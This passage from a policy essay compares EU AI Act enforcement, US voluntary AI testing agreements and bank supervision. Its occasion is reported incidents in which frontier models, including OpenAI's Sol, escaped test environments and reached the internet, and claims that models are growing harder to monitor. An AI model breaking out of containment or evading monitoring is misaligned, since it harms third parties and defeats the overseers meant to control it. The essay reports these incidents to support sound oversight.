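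The AI Office sent its first formal requests, titled "Simple request for information", on 24 August, three weeks after it gained the power to do so. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the lawyer Mätzler thought the requests' title misleading and found that the questions revealed what the office expects of developers. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's head of technology policy, said in October that the requests concerned security, outside evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. One question was whether models run in environments they cannot break out of. A developer that receives such a question can guess the right answer, as American banks had to do with their supervisors' private questions that autumn.

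The AI Office sent formal requests to OpenAI and Anthropic after judging the documents they had provided voluntarily to be insufficient, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), which draws on Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). By November the Commission wanted to know how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how each company had changed its practices since. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

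Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission could open formal investigations that month or in January, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). A spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission had asked for information and was assessing the replies.

Guidance needs this kind of escalation behind it. The AI Office first accepted what the companies offered and then demanded more, which it could not have done in July. But the process has been slower than the bank letters were. If the investigations open in January, the Commission will have started a formal case about five months after the companies' disclosures. Financial authorities told firms what to do less than four months after the Mythos announcement. The Commission's job was harder because it was trying to establish what two companies had done, but it could have published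 advice on test environments in the meantime.

Several campaign groups, researchers and two members of the European Parliament want the Commission to use all its powers. In an open letter that Uuk summarises, they object that the most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves. They want the EU to be able to check those claims, including how much computing power a company used and how its models scored in tests. Bank supervisors also start from a bank's own figures, but the problem is milder for them because they have standard forms, outside auditors and decades of practice at spotting figures that look wrong.

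### Whether the law covers a test

Both breakouts happened during testing, and the AI Act exempts the research, testing and development a company does on a model before placing it on the market. Lawyers told reporters in October that this puts the incidents outside the Commission's authority. But people familiar with the planned investigations told Bloomberg that the breakouts could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research.

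The wording of the Act supports both sides. Developers of the most advanced models must assess systemic risks that may stem from a model's "development", as well as from its sale and use. The word "development" would add very little if the Act ignored everything before release. But the exemption explicitly mentions testing. It does not cover testing in real-world conditions, but by this legislators presumably meant planned trials, not an agent that got onto the internet because somebody misjudged a security barrier.

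Much may depend on which model escaped. One of the two OpenAI models involved was Sol, the company's flagship. If OpenAI was already selling Sol in Europe at the time, the exemption probably could not apply, because the test came after the model's release. OpenAI would have a much stronger case for the exemption if nobody outside the company had used the model. Apollo Research, an organisation that studies dangerous behaviour in AI models, has argued that the Act could apply once a company puts a system to work internally, even without selling it. That would cover an agent writing the company's code, but it is not clear that testing a model counts as putting it to work.

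Bank supervisors seldom have to argue about whether a product has been released, because their powers cover the bank itself. If a bank's experimental software broke into another company, an examiner would not need to ask whether the bank had launched it. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, propose the same approach for AI, with laws that cover large developers instead of particular models or uses. The breakouts are a good argument for this approach, because if the most capable models can do damage before release, a supervisor whose authority begins at release will act too late to prevent it. The drawback is that the laws would not cover a small company that built a dangerous model.

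### What backs the American agreements

US government testers see new models because developers let them. In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give a federal institute access to their major new models before and after release. The institute, since renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, has technical staff but does not license developers. It could not fine a developer for refusing to hand over a model or for releasing one that had done badly in the tests.

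The White House announced on 3 August 2026 that it had finished a voluntary framework for evaluating advanced models. Wang (2026) reported in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* that it did not disclose the document, the measures testers would use or when companies would begin. The tests concern models' ability to hack, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*. In September, CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* that the framework was still unpublished. Developers that take part presumably know what the framework involves, but the banks that buy their models do not, nor do outsiders who might object that the tests are too easy.

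*AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes an accord that President Trump published on 29 September, with safety commitments signed by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia. The accord gave no dates for meeting the commitments, but the companies agreed some with a government task force in early December, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). By 31 December each company is to form a team to monitor model safety, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027 it should have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it will aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance.

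These promises are more definite than most of what bank supervisors requested in 2026, and the government got them a little over two months after the accord. But they are voluntary, each company will pay its own auditor, and the audits have no deadline. A company might keep its promises because it sells to the government, wants to stay on good terms with the president or fears a stricter law. The Federal Trade Commission could in principle treat a broken public promise as deceptive. A bank, by contrast, has a supervisor who will return next year and can issue an order.

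Informal federal pressure has also worked against testing. The Trump administration asked American developers not to share new models with Britain's AI Security Institute before release, but had dropped the request by October, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). Officials can easily weaken or strengthen a company's safety arrangements this way, without a law or a published decision.

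The firmest American duty on AI developers comes from California's frontier AI law, SB 53, which has applied since January 2026. It requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and report critical safety incidents to the state. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a violation. In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) expect the way California implements the law to matter well beyond the state. Officials could attach guidance to these legal duties, but an attorney general prosecutes breaches after the fact and does not send examiners to read a company's test logs.

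### The same letter to three developers

Suppose that in March 2027 the AI Office writes to every developer of advanced models about how they test their models' hacking skills. It asks them to disconnect these tests from the internet, have someone outside the test team check the isolation, and report any escape within 24 hours.

The first company has signed the code and has already sent the AI Office a framework in which it promises to contain its models. The office's staff can therefore compare the letter with the framework and ask about any gap at their next meeting. The company will probably agree to most of the letter, because it wants to keep the easier treatment that signatories get and because disconnecting a test is much less trouble than an investigation.

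The second company has not signed and argues, perhaps with good reason, that its agents need live internet access because attackers will have it too. The letter doesn't bind the company, so the AI Office has to ask for the company's documents, decide whether the company's method is safe enough, and perhaps negotiate. If the company offers to limit its agents to a short list of websites, the Commission can make that offer a binding commitment. This takes months, but the result fits the company better than the letter did.

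A third company is testing an unreleased model in Nevada and does not plan to sell it in Europe until the following year. It ignores the letter and cites the research exemption. The AI Office can remind the company that it will eventually want to enter the European market, but a stricter review at launch will not help European victims if the model escapes before then.

Now suppose the American testing centre sends the letter instead. No federal duty backs it, so all three companies may ignore it. California could act if one of them had promised isolated tests in its published framework and then broken the promise, but that gives a cautious lawyer a reason to remove the promise from the next version. A law that holds companies to their own commitments works much better when someone else can decide whether those commitments are good enough.

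### Supervisors for AI companies: the proposals and the objections

*From Principles to Rules* (Schuett and colleagues, 2024) gives the most systematic answer to how specific such demands should be. It contrasts a principle, such as that AI systems should be safe and secure, with a rule that prescribes a particular test. Rules are easier to enforce, but they date quickly and encourage box-ticking. The paper works through nine safety practices, including model evaluations, information-sharing and protecting a model from theft. It recommends starting with binding principles, having regulators watch closely how developers apply them, and building up expertise fast. Requirements should probably become more specific as everyone learns.

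This advice assumes that the risks are poorly understood and that developers are best placed to invent safety practices. Both assumptions still look true of test environments in 2026, although the breakouts show that developers make mistakes. The EU has adopted the principles and, in the code, a good deal of detail. It has made less progress on close oversight, and without that, a broad principle lets each developer judge its own compliance.

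In *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, Peter Wills argues that supervision may be the best way to manage the risks without stifling innovation. The longer *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers* describes supervisors as officials with broad discretion and powers to gather information, who sometimes face little accountability yet often do the job well. Supervision is attractive for AI because a supervisor who sees inside a company can react to a new danger before anyone has written a rule about it. But supervision does not always work. Silicon Valley Bank failed even though its supervisors saw inside it and had the power to act.

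Some objections concern capture, where a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees. A writer for the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, noted that AI companies have useful knowledge and a clear conflict of interest when governments set the terms of regulation, but still expected some form of licensing to be necessary. Capture could be worse in AI than in banking because so few companies understand frontier models, and a supervisor would have to hire and learn from them. The AI Office already chairs a taskforce of the code's signatories that discusses how to apply the code. This is a sensible way to keep the advice practical, but the people the models might harm are not signatories.

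Independent experts are a partial remedy. The Commission appointed a panel of 60 in June 2026 to advise on general-purpose models, according to *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026). They can warn the AI Office about a risk or tell it that a company's test proves nothing, but as part-time advisers they can't replace permanent staff. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) similarly argues that American policy should not leave the public to accept AI systems' high-stakes outputs on "institutional faith". A supervisor without its own evidence would mostly be giving official approval to developers' assurances.

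The fear of unaccountable pressure is a reason to limit a supervisor's powers, since every power that would make it effective would also make it harder to resist. Because chatbots answer questions about politics, an official who can delay a model over its hacking skills could also hint that approval would come sooner if it answered differently about the president. The Supreme Court's ruling in NRA v. Vullo would forbid the crudest version of this, but a developer waiting for approval might never complain. Limiting the supervisor to a short list of dangers, such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control, would reduce the risk. So would requiring it to put any request to delay or change a model in writing, with reasons.

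Publishing combined findings without naming firms would be harder in AI than in banking because there are so few frontier developers. If a supervisor reported that one of five had tested a hacking agent on a computer with a live internet connection, journalists would quickly identify the company. The supervisor could instead wait until the company had fixed the problem and then publish its name, as accident investigators do.
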